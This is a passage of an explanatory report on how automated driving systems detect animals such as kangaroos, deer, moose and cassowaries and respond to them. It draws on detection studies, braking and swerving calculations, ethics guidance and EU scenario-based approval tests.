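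In August 2026 Volvo Cars introduced Large Animal Alert, which warns drivers when another Volvo has detected a large animal on or near the road ahead. Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals* gives deer and sheep as examples. Volvo offers the feature in Europe, the United States and Canada, but does not list Australia. In Europe the alerts draw on a scheme through which carmakers and road authorities share hazard reports, and North America has no comparable scheme, according to The Next Web (2026). A car that moves to another region can therefore lose a source of warnings as well as meet new animals.

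Tesla introduced its driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in Australia in September 2025 (Haghani, *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*). Zuduo Zheng, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used it daily on Queensland roads for more than 100 days. They recorded over 500 safety-critical events and intervened on every trip. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026) describes trouble with school-zone speed limits, railway crossings, roundabouts and a small bridge near his home, but does not mention animals. The car may have coped well with animals or met very few.

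Zheng argues that everyday problems like these deserve attention before rare ones. That makes sense in suburban Brisbane, but kangaroos are an everyday problem on country roads at dusk. He notes that Waymo is exploring robotaxi operations in Australia. A city service would meet fewer kangaroos, except in Canberra, which Volvo calls one of the country's hotspots for kangaroo collisions.

### How the local animals change the problem

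Each kind of animal tests different assumptions in the software.

| Animal | What is unusual about it | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moose, camel | Body at windscreen height on long, thin legs | An obstacle is solid at bumper height |
| Kangaroo | Leaves the ground and changes its outline | Objects touch the road and keep their shape |
| Deer | Leaps barriers and often follows another deer | The road is clear once one animal has crossed |
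| Cattle in Indian traffic | Stand or lie in the lane among vehicles | Animals soon leave the road |
| Cat, raccoon, small dog | Lower than most bumpers | An obstacle rises well above the road surface |

The pulses of the lidar described earlier are 17 cm apart at 50 metres, so if it is mounted low on the car, a moose's leg 12 cm wide can fall between them. A lidar on the roof hits the body, but the software must not dismiss a body with a gap underneath as an overhanging branch. In a collision, the car knocks the legs away and the body slides over the bonnet into the windscreen, so slowing down is valuable even when it is too late to stop. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, told Smithsonian Magazine in *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill* that driving more slowly is the first step towards fewer moose collisions. Camels have a similar build, but they often cross desert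 roads, where warm tarmac is a problem for thermal cameras.

Kangaroos are much lighter than moose, so dodging one can be more dangerous than hitting it. An Australian study cited by GoAuto found that 42 per cent of animal-related road deaths between 1990 and 1997 involved a driver taking evasive action. A developer who had tuned the balance between braking and swerving for moose would have to retune it for kangaroos.

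The usual figure for kangaroo collisions is 20,000 a year, which Volvo took from the motoring association NRMA. FleetOwner reports that the insurer AAMI reviewed 20,000 claims involving animals in 2015 and that kangaroos accounted for 88 per cent, or about 17,600. Dutton's *The Development and Performance Testing of a Large Animal Activated Roadside Monitoring* cites over 19,000 animal collisions in 2022 from the same insurer. The usual figure may therefore include other animals, but its order of magnitude is probably right for collisions that lead to a claim. RACV's *How to avoid kangaroo collisions in Victoria* says kangaroo collisions are rising in that state.

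In India, drivers regularly meet stray cattle and dogs on highways, on rural roads and in some cities. Gupta and colleagues designed their dashcam system for these conditions. It sends a stop signal if it detects an animal in the car's lane. If the animal is outside the lane, the system follows its position over five frames and sends the signal if the animal is close and moving towards the lane. The researchers report that the system gave a warning in 84 per cent of the cases in which an animal outside the lane later entered it.

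But the system needs to locate the lane, and the researchers acknowledge that their lane detection goes wrong on roads without markings. On those roads, it could recognise a cow and still miss the danger. A cow standing still at the edge of the lane also triggers no warning until it moves, and one lying in the lane may stay there long after the car has stopped. The software may also not recognise the vehicles around the cattle. FleetOwner reported in 2017 that recognition software could not identify about 15 per cent of the vehicles on Indian roads. There seem to be no reliable national counts of collisions with cattle in India, or with camels in any country.

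A developer that moves from highways to city streets has to handle different animals even within the same country, because cats, dogs and raccoons matter most in cities. Magnusson told CarAdvice that detecting cats and dogs was not a priority for Volvo because "for the safety it's not an issue". He was talking about the safety of people, and his team was working on highway collisions. A robotaxi developed with the same priorities would be unprepared for most of the animals that robotaxis are known to have hit.

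### A kangaroo detector trained in simulation

In 2018, there were too few labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic to train a network, and earlier work on other animals offered little help. One team had tested a moose detector on a ridden Icelandic horse that mostly stood still. Another had used only daylight side views of moose and deer. In *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018) therefore decided to generate the pictures.

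The team at Deakin University in Victoria recorded how kangaroos stand, walk and hop, and applied the movements to three-dimensional models. They placed the models in four simulated highway scenes and viewed them from 10 to 50 metres away at roughly the height of a car's camera. This produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. The simulation drew the boxes automatically from each kangaroo's position. Two scenes supplied the training images and the other two the test images. Depth images also avoid the hopping error, since the sensor measures distance directly.

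The network reached an average precision of 92.1 per cent on the simulated test images. It did best on kangaroos seen from the side and worst on those seen from behind, at 72 per cent, probably because the data contained few back views. The team then tested it on more than 250 real depth images, taken at night in an urban area with a Microsoft Kinect, and it still scored 86.2 per cent.

A smaller network in the same study ran almost twice as fast and scored 89.3 per cent on the simulated images, nearly as high as the larger one, but its score fell to 54.7 per cent on the real images. A developer who tested only in simulation might well have chosen the smaller network for its speed.

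The results do not show that the larger network would work on a highway either. The Kinect was made for living rooms and has a range of only a few metres. All the test images contained a kangaroo, so the test could not measure how often the network would raise a false alarm on an empty road. The network processed nine frames a second on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 3 metres between frames. Stopping from that speed takes about 70 metres with the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, so even perfect detection at 50 metres would be too late.

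### A roadside system that labelled its own data

The southern cassowary is a large flightless bird of northern Queensland, and road deaths threaten its survival. *Endangered Alert* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) presents a roadside system that detects cassowaries and lights up a warning sign for drivers. Its cameras recorded more than 60,000 vehicles a week but only 17 cassowaries, so people would have had to search through many pictures to label a few birds.

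The researchers started with 89 colour pictures of cassowaries from the web and seven thermal ones. They used a large open-vocabulary model to find the bird in each picture, adding related names such as "flightless bird" and "black ratite" to help it (ratites are the group that includes emus and ostriches). Another program cut out the birds and pasted them into pictures of the actual roadside. The researchers used these artificial pictures to train a small network that could run on a computer beside the road.

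That network then selected pictures from the live cameras, and the system sent about 1.5 per cent of all recorded data to the large model. The large model labelled the pictures, keeping only high-confidence detections, and the researchers retrained the small network on the labels. They repeated this nine times between February and June 2024, and no person labelled any pictures for training.

The first network, trained only on artificial pictures, found 4.2 per cent of the cassowaries within 100 metres, averaged over individual pictures. The figure rose to 45 per cent by late March and 74 per cent by late April, and the last network reached 78.5 per cent. All ten networks wrongly reported a cassowary in just under 0.4 per cent of the pictures without one, so the gains did not come from accepting more false alarms. Between 100 and 200 metres, even the last network found only 30 per cent. According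 to Dutton, the project aimed to detect cassowaries reliably at 200 to 300 metres.

Unlike the cassowary detector, which started poorly, the Deakin detector did well on real images after training only in simulation. Colour pictures vary more than depth images with light, vegetation and weather, and the cassowaries were much farther away than the Kinect could measure. The Queensland test also included thousands of pictures without an animal. Artificial data may therefore be more useful for some sensors than for others, and a developer cannot assume that training on it will carry over to real images.

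The late-April network controlled the warning sign for 62 days in May and June. The system detected 194 cassowary visits, missed six and raised 59 false alarms, or about one a day. The network missed about a quarter of the birds in single pictures, but the system caught 97 per cent of the visits because it combined many pictures of each visit from several cameras. The true share may be somewhat lower, because people checked sightings that the networks had first reported, and both may have missed some birds.

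False alarms rose in early June, when the weather changed. The network had learned from pictures from March and April, and the new conditions caused errors even though the roadside and the birds were the same. A later network, trained on data up to early June, did better on the recorded pictures, but the trial was nearly over and the team did not install it.

Adding related names improved detection in 17 of 19 categories on a standard collection of photographs, but worsened it for sheep and cows. The extra names for sheep included "llama" and "ibex", which led the model to mistake other things for sheep. Anyone who uses this method for livestock would need to check the labels first.

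A driverless car could use similar self-labelling, but its background changes constantly and it passes each animal only once. A fixed camera at a known crossing place collects pictures of rare animals much faster. Another roadside trial, with thermal and optical cameras, began in 2026 on the Monaro Highway between Canberra and Cooma. It aims to detect kangaroos, deer and wombats, but covers only 300 metres of road (Vázquez, 2026, *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway*). Such systems could give car developers local training pictures, or warn driverless cars directly on the stretches they cover.

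### What to check before entering a new region

A list of national species is too coarse, because the fauna can change within a small country. Hwang and Jo (2024), in *Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions and Mitigation*, analysed nine years of roadkill surveys along 4,561 km of South Korean roads. The surveyors found 13,606 dead wild animals of 143 species. Water deer accounted for up to 30 per cent of the roadkill in parts of the mainland, but none live on the island of Jeju, where Siberian weasels made up 35 per cent. A company that had tested its cars only on Jeju would have no experience of water deer, the largest of the species that often die on the mainland's roads. (Developers also have to estimate how many kinds of animal their cars have yet to meet.)

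The most dangerous months also differ by region. In South Korea, road deaths of water deer peak in May and June, while crashes with animals in the United States peak in autumn. A test programme run in South Korea from October to March would miss the water deer peak. The timing also varies by species: Korean raccoon dogs die on roads mostly between September and November, weasels in both spring and autumn, and chipmunks hardly at all in winter. In Australia, the risk spikes at a predictable time each year, according to *Animal collision season arrives as motor cover downgrades climb* (Libatique, 2026).

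Kangaroos are most active around sunrise and sunset, and the time of sunset can vary by hours over the year. In Stockholm, for example, the sun sets before 3 pm in late December and after 10 pm in late June. An ODD that excludes fixed hours can therefore let a car drive through dusk for part of the year. A limit based on the height of the sun would better match the hours when the animals are active.

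A developer needs to check the fences along its routes in a new region. Fraser Shilling, who directs the California Roadkill Observation System, told Smithsonian Magazine that fences combined with wildlife crossings could almost eliminate collisions in some places, as the World Economic Forum reports. The Korean results are more mixed. Fences were associated with fewer deaths of raccoon dogs and hares but more deaths of water deer. Authorities may build fences where deer already cross, so this doesn't show that fences attract deer. The analysis also compared places where one species died with places where others did, so "more" and "fewer" are relative to other animals. The developer needs to know whether local species can jump over or dig under the fence, where the fence ends, and whether an animal that gets onto the road can get off again.

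Wildlife surveys do not cover livestock, so a developer has to ask farmers and the police where farmers let cattle roam and when they move herds along public roads. These habits can change with the season. A moving herd may also come with a herder who waves at the car to stop or go round.

Burton recommends that engineers write down their assumptions about the environment and question them at every stage. If they had listed "every object touches the road", someone comparing that assumption with the behaviour of kangaroos would probably have spotted the problem before the car reached Tidbinbilla. Burton also says that a developer who cannot argue convincingly that the system is safe should restrict the ODD until they can. For example, a robotaxi company in Canberra might carry passengers only in daylight on slower streets, while cars with safety drivers record kangaroos at dusk for a full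 year.

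## What should the car do once it has noticed an animal?

A driverless car that has detected an animal can slow down early, brake hard, steer around it, stop and wait, sound the horn, or accept the impact. It can combine some of these, but it often has only a second or two to choose.

| Response | Occupants | Following traffic | The animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow early | Almost no risk | Impatient drivers may overtake | Has more time to leave |
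| Brake hard | Standing or unbelted passengers may fall | May hit the car from behind | Usually safer, unless the car runs out of room |
| Steer around | Car may hit a tree or an oncoming vehicle | May collide with the car in the next lane | May run into the car's new path |
| Stop and wait | Another vehicle may hit the stopped car | Same collision, mostly on fast, dark roads | Safe while the car stands still |
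| Sound the horn | Almost no risk | May startle other drivers | May bolt the wrong way |
| Accept the impact | Deadly with a moose, harmless with a squirrel | May hit the carcass | Injury or death |

### How much room braking needs

EU approval rules for driverless vehicles contain a formula for the warning time a car needs to avoid a collision by braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies it to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists entering the car's lane, and lists results only up to 60 km/h. The physics is the same for a deer that stops in the lane:

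*t* = *v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *s*/2

Here *v* is the car's speed and *b* its deceleration, 6 metres per second squared. The car takes *r* = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take *s* = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. The first term comes from the braking distance, *v*²/(2*b*), which a car at constant speed *v* would cover in *v*/(2*b*) seconds. The brakes average about half force while they build up, so that phase adds half its length, or 0.15 seconds.

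The car needs 1.4 seconds, or 20 metres, at 50 km/h and 2.6 seconds, or 71 metres, at 100 km/h. These figures assume good grip and leave out the time the software takes to recognise the danger.

A deer can give much less warning than that. *Combined Radar and Magnetometer Sensor Network with LoRa-Mediated Awareness* (2026), which simulates a roadside warning system, assumes that large animals cross at 4 metres per second and flee at 6. At the lower speed, a deer standing 2 metres from the lane reaches it in half a second. If the car is also half a second away when the deer bolts, a car travelling at 100 km/h is 14 metres away and hits the deer at about 94 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h is 7 metres away and hits it at about 44 km/h. Braking slows the car by only about 6 km/h in either case, but the slower car has less than a quarter of the energy at impact.

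If the car has a little more room to brake, the speed chosen beforehand can determine whether it hits the animal at all. The next table assumes that a deer runs into the lane 40 metres ahead and freezes.

| Speed beforehand | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the deer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20 m | Stops in time |
| 70 km/h | 36 m | Stops in time |
| 80 km/h | 47 m | 32 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 71 m | 70 km/h |

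If engineers eliminated the 0.1-second delay, the car travelling at 100 km/h would still hit the deer at 67 km/h. Driving at 80 km/h instead would reduce the impact speed to 32 km/h. Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h through two kilometres of woodland adds about half a minute to the trip.

A sensible maximum speed is one from which the car can stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a deer. If that distance is 50 metres, the maximum is about 83 km/h. Where bushes grow close to the road, the car should go slower, because a deer can come out much closer to the car.

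### Which way will it run?

Drivers often assume that an animal will get out of the way, and many animals do. To find out when deer move away, Blackwell, Seamans and DeVault (2014), in *White-Tailed Deer Response to Vehicle Approach*, used a thermal camera to find wild deer on or near the road at night on a fenced NASA site in Ohio, then accelerated towards them in a pickup truck with its high beams on. They analysed 63 approaches at 20 to about 90 km/h.

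The deer began to flee at a median distance of 69 metres, with a range of 0 to 368 metres. In ten approaches the deer did not react, and in 23 deer ran across the road in front of the truck. In eight of those crossings, the deer had been standing between the road and a fence, with the nearest cover on the other side.

The truck's speed had no measurable effect on how close it got before the deer fled, so a faster vehicle leaves both the deer and the vehicle less time to react. Half the deer stayed put until the truck was within 69 metres, which is too close for a car to stop from 100 km/h. Blackwell and colleagues suspect that deer judge vehicle speed poorly, especially at night, when they mainly see the headlights. They recommend slower traffic on roads where collisions are frequent. They studied a single herd, which hunters shoot at every year, so the median may well differ elsewhere. The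 wide spread in flight distances matters more for a driverless car, because the car can't reliably predict what a deer will do at 50 metres from its calm behaviour at 100.

Fleeing early does not necessarily keep an animal safe either. Blackwell and colleagues cite a study of four species from the kangaroo family in which the species that fled at the greatest distances were hit more often.

Engineers at Ford have tried to predict the paths of individual deer. For *FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving* (2023), Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues recorded 26,127 thermal images on night drives in rural Michigan. Their software detects each deer, discards those that pose little risk and forecasts the paths of the rest. Two difficulties were the animals' sudden movements and the grass that hid the legs of most of the deer they recorded.

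Their network combines a deer's past path with the movement of its body, its surroundings and the car's own motion. For forecasts one second ahead, its average error was 0.13, compared with 0.42 for a simpler network that used only the past path. These units are normalised and do not convert directly into metres. The error rose to 0.31 at two seconds and 0.41 at four. A car at 100 km/h needs 2.6 seconds of warning, so it would have to rely on the longer, less accurate forecasts.

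The network also needs two seconds of observations of a deer before it can make a forecast. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 127 metres while it collects them and then brakes to a stop. If it waits for a confident forecast before braking, it may therefore not have enough room to stop. Slowing as soon as it detects the deer also gives the network more time to make the forecast.

Collecting enough data for every species would be impractical, but forecasts may not need to be species-specific. In *Forecasting Motion in the Wild*, Thakkar, Ginosar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 300 hours of animal video. It follows points on an animal's body and predicts where they will go over about the next two seconds. It produced plausible movements even for caribou, which made up 0.025 per cent of the training data. Training on many species also seemed to give better forecasts than training only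 on lions, tigers and leopards, although the researchers tested the two on different clips.

As with detection scores, the average obscures weak results. On a measure of how close the predicted points came to the real ones, the network scored 60 per cent, while guessing that the animal would not move scored 54. On the clips with the most movement, the network scored 26 per cent and the guess 12. A car developer needs the second comparison, because an animal that stays still on the verge is no danger. The test also allowed the network five attempts at each clip and counted only the best. A car cannot identify the right forecast in advance, so it has to leave room for all the plausible ones.

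A second deer may follow the first, so an ADS should stay slow until it has passed the crossing place, even if its sensors show an empty road. The car's braking may also affect the animal. *Combined Radar and Magnetometer Sensor Network with LoRa-Mediated Awareness* assumes in its model a 15 per cent chance that a crossing animal freezes when it perceives a vehicle braking hard, but this figure is not a measurement.

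### Size matters more than species

Knowing the species can help the car predict how an animal will move. An expert interviewed for *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) said that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries tend to follow set paths. But to decide how hard to brake to protect the people in the car, the software mainly needs the animal's size and mass.

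If a two-tonne car hits a 4 kg cat at 50 km/h, it slows by about 0.1 km/h. If it hits a 400 kg moose, it slows by about 8 km/h, and the moose's body may come through the windscreen. Oddone Aquino and Nkomo (2021) note in *Spatio-Temporal Patterns and Consequences of Road Kills* that people are most at risk from large animals, and that hitting a frog is unlikely to affect the car at all.

Size is also easier to measure reliably than species. In online videos that Tran and colleagues collected, Tesla's display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. A braking rule based on the label might make the car respond differently each time, while a rule based on measured height and width would give the same response throughout. But an empty cardboard box can be as big as a calf, so the software still needs some evidence that the object is heavy or alive.

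### Brake or swerve?

Nearly all American road-safety advice is to brake and stay in the lane. The City of Bloomington in Indiana warns that a deer may run into a swerving vehicle, and that the driver may hit another car or leave the road. According to the US Postal Service's safety advice, *Deer crossing*, many serious crashes happen when drivers swerve to avoid a deer. Swerving can also cost the driver money. An insurance agent told the Dayton Daily News that a driver who dodges a deer and hits a tree may be found at fault, whereas hitting the deer shouldn't raise the premium.

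The evidence for this advice is weaker than its confident tone suggests. Consumer Reports cites an IIHS estimate that about 20 per cent of crash deaths result from a vehicle leaving the road and striking a solid object, but that figure covers all crashes, most of which do not involve animals. The Australian finding that 42 per cent of animal-related road deaths involved evasive action is more relevant, but it does not count drivers who swerved and were unharmed.

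Swerving takes less room than braking. If a car has to move 2 metres sideways, accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared and takes a quarter of a second to begin, it needs about 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h it travels 16 metres in that time, only slightly less than the 20 metres it needs to stop. At 100 km/h it travels 32 metres, compared with 71 metres to stop. Steering therefore saves the most distance at high speed, when losing control is also most dangerous.

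The car also has to choose a side. MetLife's *How to Avoid Hitting a Deer* advises against swerving in general, but says that a driver who can manoeuvre safely should often aim for where the animal came from, because a frightened animal usually stands still or keeps going in the same direction. When a dog ran out from the right, Tesla's robotaxi in Austin instead moved left, the way the dog was running, and hit it. But passing behind an animal fails if it doubles back, and a herd may leave no gap to aim for.

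Unlike a startled driver, an ADS can check the next lane and the traffic behind at the same moment, and calculate how sharply the tyres allow it to turn. A small, controlled move into a clear lane is therefore more defensible for an ADS than for a person. It is still sensible for the car to brake first and leave its lane only when the sensors show that the next lane is clear and the animal is large enough to endanger the occupants. For a cat or a fox, the car should generally move over only within its lane.

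If the car can no longer avoid a large animal, it should at least stay on the road. Automotive Fleet reports that vehicles often run off the road after hitting an animal, and recommends releasing the brakes just before impact. The Flood Law Firm's *Steps to Take When Deer Cross the Road* gives similar advice because hard braking can make the front of the car dip. An ADS could time the release precisely, but releasing the brakes 0.2 seconds before impact means hitting the animal about 4 km/h faster. Developers would need crash tests to find out whether reducing the dip justifies the extra speed.

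### Should a car brake hard for a squirrel, a cat or a dog?

The main danger of braking hard for a small animal is a collision with the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car hits the first at about 33 km/h. If the front car brakes only half as hard, the driver behind can stop in time, but the front car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it would hit an animal between those distances that hard braking would have avoided.

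The right response therefore depends on the traffic as well as the animal. MetLife tells drivers to brake firmly unless there is a car directly behind them. A person has little time to check the mirror, while an ADS can keep track of the gap behind it continuously. On an empty road, with everyone belted in, it can brake hard even for a squirrel at little risk to anyone. (It still has to be fairly sure that the squirrel is real, because frequent false alarms would make for a miserable ride.)

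Standing passengers make the choice harder. For a shuttle bus carrying them, the European Commission assumes gentle braking of 2.4 metres per second squared when another vehicle cuts in, but the full 6 for a pedestrian or cyclist. It thus accepts a greater risk of passengers falling when the person outside isn't protected by a vehicle. It gives no figure for a dog. The bus needs 42 metres to stop from 50 km/h at the gentle rate, so the choice of rate could easily decide whether the dog survives.

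Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, put the protection of human life first. Its seventh rule requires systems to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. If nobody would be hurt, the commission adds, protecting "highly developed animals" should take priority over avoiding simple property damage. A car should therefore scrape a parked van to save a dog, but only if it can rule out injuring anyone.

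This ranking is easy to apply when outcomes are certain, but on the road they rarely are. Suppose braking hard for a dog carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone in the car behind. Under a strict reading of the ranking, the car should hit the dog. Many drivers would brake, and most people would probably not blame them. Neither passage gives a limit on how much risk to people is acceptable for an animal's sake, but a developer has to set one somewhere in the software.

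Some researchers argue that developers should count harm to animals explicitly. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals* (Bendel, 2014) treats driver assistance as a subject for animal ethics as well as machine ethics. One expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues pointed out that engineers can make avoiding animals a parameter, and imagined a button that turns it on or off. A company that programs its cars not to brake for cats has had time to think about that choice, which a driver who hits a cat usually has not, so it is harder to call the death an accident.

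The experts did not agree on how to rank the animals. One admitted to valuing a dog's life above a spider's because dogs are cuddly. Another asked whether rarity should matter, given that some species have only a few hundred members left. A third said that only individuals can suffer, not species. If rarity counts, a car in Queensland would need to recognise a cassowary, not just measure its size. The expert who proposed the button also said that a delivery vehicle that spares animals will be slower and earn less.

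Someone who counts only human injuries and someone who also counts animals would disagree mainly over cats and small dogs, when the risk to people is low but not zero. Both would brake hard for a moose, but not for a squirrel with a motorcycle close behind. Braking for dogs can also protect people, because a crawling child is about as tall as a medium-sized dog and the software may confuse them. Driving slowly past parked cars and dark verges, in line with the commission's call for "defensive and anticipatory" driving, would prevent many of these situations.

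### After an impact

A car may not detect that it has hit a small animal. At 30 km/h, hitting a 4 kg cat slows a two-tonne car by 0.06 km/h, and a wheel going over the body may feel like a pothole. Combining signals gives better evidence. If the software was tracking a small animal that disappeared at the bumper, and the car then registered a bump, the software should assume a collision.

The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle to aim to stop safely after an accident. It may resume normal driving only after self-checks or an operator confirm that it is in a safe operational state. This confirmation protects against driving on with a broken sensor or a leaking brake line, but it would not necessarily reveal an injured animal or person under the car. The vehicle must also record any "detected collision", so it makes no such record of a strike it fails to detect.

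KitKat's death shows why a car should check underneath before it moves off, even if it has not hit anything. The closest EU rules to this cover automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. In one test in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), testers place the "smallest relevant object" around a stationary car, and the car must not start. But that object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the test description does not include placing it under the car. A robotaxi without sensors underneath could track anything that goes under it and, if it does not come out, stay put until a remote operator or someone on the street has checked.

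Human drivers who hit a deer are advised to pull over, stay in the car and call the authorities, because an injured deer can be dangerous. A driverless taxi can follow most of this advice, but it has to tell its passengers why it has stopped, and somebody at the company has to make the call. If the injured animal is a pet, the company should quickly call a vet or animal control.

The law may also require a report. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 obliges a driver to stop after an accident that injures a horse, cattle, an ass, a mule, a sheep, a pig, a goat or a dog. The driver must give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, or report the accident to the police within 24 hours. Cats and deer are not on the list, although damage to another vehicle or injury to another person can trigger the same duty. In the United States, The Flood Law Firm says some states require drivers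 to report deer collisions, especially those that cause damage or injury. These duties were written for a driver who knows what the car has hit. An operator can meet them only if its cars detect the impact and can tell, or show a person on video, whether the animal was a dog or a cat.

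## How do scenario-based tests cover animals?

A car may drive for months without meeting a deer at night, so developers stage the encounter on a test track or in a simulator. They cannot stage every version of it, so they usually describe the situation in words, work out what can vary, and choose exact values for each test run.

### From a sentence to a test run

"An animal enters the lane ahead of the car on a rural road" is a functional scenario, meaning a test situation described in words. Engineers, regulators and biologists can all discuss it, but nobody can run it yet because it doesn't specify the animal or the car's speed.

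To get a logical scenario, engineers replace the words with parameters and give each parameter a range. The table lists five parameters for this example, with widely spaced values from each range.

| Parameter | Range | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 40–100 km/h | 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| Distance ahead when the animal starts to cross | 20–100 m | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| Speed of the animal | 1–6 m/s | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
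| Height of the animal's back | 0.2–1.8 m | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.8 |
| Light | Darkness to full daylight | Night, dusk, day |

A concrete scenario has one exact value for each parameter. For example, the car is travelling at 80 km/h at night when an animal 40 metres ahead, its back one metre off the ground, starts to cross at 2 metres per second. Because the values are fixed, a crew can repeat the test with another car or a new version of the software and compare the results.

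The grid has 4 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 3, or 1,440 combinations. If a crew needs 15 minutes per run, running them all once takes 360 hours, or nine working weeks. But the five parameters leave out, among other things, whether the animal keeps going, stops in the lane or turns back, whether it comes from the left or the right, and whether the road is wet or dry. Adding just these three multiplies the total by 12, to 17,280 runs, which would take the crew about two years.

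Developers therefore run a sample, most simply by drawing combinations at random. A car might fail only when the smallest animal crosses at night and the car is travelling at 100 km/h. Those conditions cover 30 of the 1,440 combinations, and a random sample of 50 runs has about a one in three chance of including none of them.

Another way is to choose the runs so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. The grid has 30 pairs of distance and animal speed, so this takes at least 30 runs, and usually not many more. Such a sample includes the smallest animal at night and 100 km/h at night, but it may never combine all three in the same run. Developers can reduce this risk by sampling in rounds. If the car brakes late for a small animal at dusk, they next try slightly smaller animals, dimmer light and higher speeds until they know where the failures begin.

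### Which runs count as a pass?

A tester cannot require the car to avoid the animal in every case. If a car brakes as the EU formula in the previous section assumes, it can stop in time for an animal that halts in the lane in 14 of the grid's 20 combinations of car speed and distance. In the other six, such as 100 km/h with the animal 60 metres ahead, it cannot stop in time even if it reacts at once. A sensible criterion for those six is how much speed the car loses before the impact.

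The requirement to avoid contact can also be too easy to meet. In one such case, the car is travelling at 80 km/h when a deer 40 metres ahead starts to cross at 4 metres per second. The deer is 1.2 metres long and starts 2 metres from the car's path, which is 2 metres wide, so it clears the path after 1.3 seconds. The car takes 1.8 seconds to reach the crossing point without braking, so it would pass this test even if its software never detected the deer.

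At 2 metres per second, the same deer is in the car's path from 1.0 to 2.6 seconds after it starts moving. A car that brakes immediately reaches it after about 2.5 seconds and hits it at 32 km/h, so the slower deer is the harder test. Because a car can brake immediately and still hit the deer, test crews should record when the car detected the animal and when it began to brake, as well as whether it hit anything.

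### What the EU regulation requires

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for driverless vehicles that work in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves, and scenarios are central to it. It requires these vehicles to detect and respond to every object and event that matters for driving in their ODD. Its list of examples includes motor vehicles, bicycles, wheelchair users, pedestrians, roadworks, emergency vehicles, and obstacles such as debris and lost cargo, but not animals.

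Animals are still covered, because the list is explicitly incomplete and a cow standing in the lane is clearly an obstacle. But debris and lost cargo mostly stay where they fall, so a developer who works only from these examples may prepare only for obstacles that do not move.

Animals do appear in an appendix that explains how manufacturers should derive further scenarios from an ODD. An example table there matches types of object with events, and it gives four kinds of event for animals:

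- standing still in the lane
- moving into or out of the lane
- standing or moving in the next lane
- standing or moving on the shoulder

A second table matches events with suitable responses. Ten of its 16 rows concern vehicles, four concern cyclists and two concern pedestrians. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the responses are to yield, slow down or stop. No row covers an animal crossing the road, so the manufacturer has to decide when the car should brake hard and for which animals. Both tables are only examples, and a careful manufacturer would add a response for animals, though a careless one could copy the second table without doing so.

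The numerical requirements also leave out animals. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing in plain view at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

A deer crossing at 4 metres per second, the speed used above, is moving at 14.4 km/h, just below the limit for cyclists. A car that meets the cyclist requirement can brake well enough for that deer if it detects the deer as early as it would a cyclist, but meeting the requirement does not show that it does. A deer fleeing at 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h, is beyond both limits, and many deer cross roads where cars travel faster than 60 km/h.

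The criterion for hidden pedestrians could also work for animals that come out of the trees late. In four of the six combinations of speed and distance where the car cannot stop, full braking reduces the speed by at least 20 km/h. The exceptions are 80 and 100 km/h with the animal 20 metres ahead.

### The compulsory track tests

Before approving a vehicle, the authority must carry out or witness a set of physical tests. The collision-avoidance tests use a stationary car, a motorcycle, and pedestrians and cyclists who stand, cross or move along the lane. They also use objects that the car cannot drive over, such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a ball. None of the tests requires an animal. The authority may add other scenarios from the vehicle's ODD and choose the parameter values, so whether a car is tested with a dummy deer depends largely on the authority.

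One compulsory test could work against small animals. It checks that the car does not start an emergency stop demanding more than 5 metres per second squared of deceleration when a "passable object" lies in its lane. The European Commission defines this as an object that the car can roll over without unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. The examples are a manhole lid and a small branch, but a duck or a hedgehog arguably fits the definition too.

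That limit still allows the car to brake for a duck. Braking at 5 metres per second squared stops it from 50 km/h in about 19 metres once the brakes are fully on, compared with 16 metres at 6 metres per second squared. The car can pass the test by braking firmly, but it can also pass if its software ignores all low objects on the road, which is easier to design. A test that placed a branch in the lane on one run and a resting duck on the next would distinguish the two designs.

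The definition follows from the regulation's purpose, which is to limit risk to occupants and other road users. Killing a small animal such as a hedgehog counts against the car only if the collision also endangers people.

Beyond the compulsory tests, manufacturers must generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the regulation doesn't list, and show that the car is safe in untested conditions. They should also not limit their parameter ranges to values already in databases. For example, a manufacturer that had recorded no deer crossing faster than 4 metres per second would still have to consider faster deer. How well these duties protect anyone depends on how closely the authority checks the manufacturer's scenarios.

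In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation, mainly by adding rules for cars that park themselves. The list of examples, the two tables and the crossing speeds stayed the same. The only new rule that refers to animals is that a self-parking car not meant to carry anyone while it parks must not operate with a person or an animal inside.

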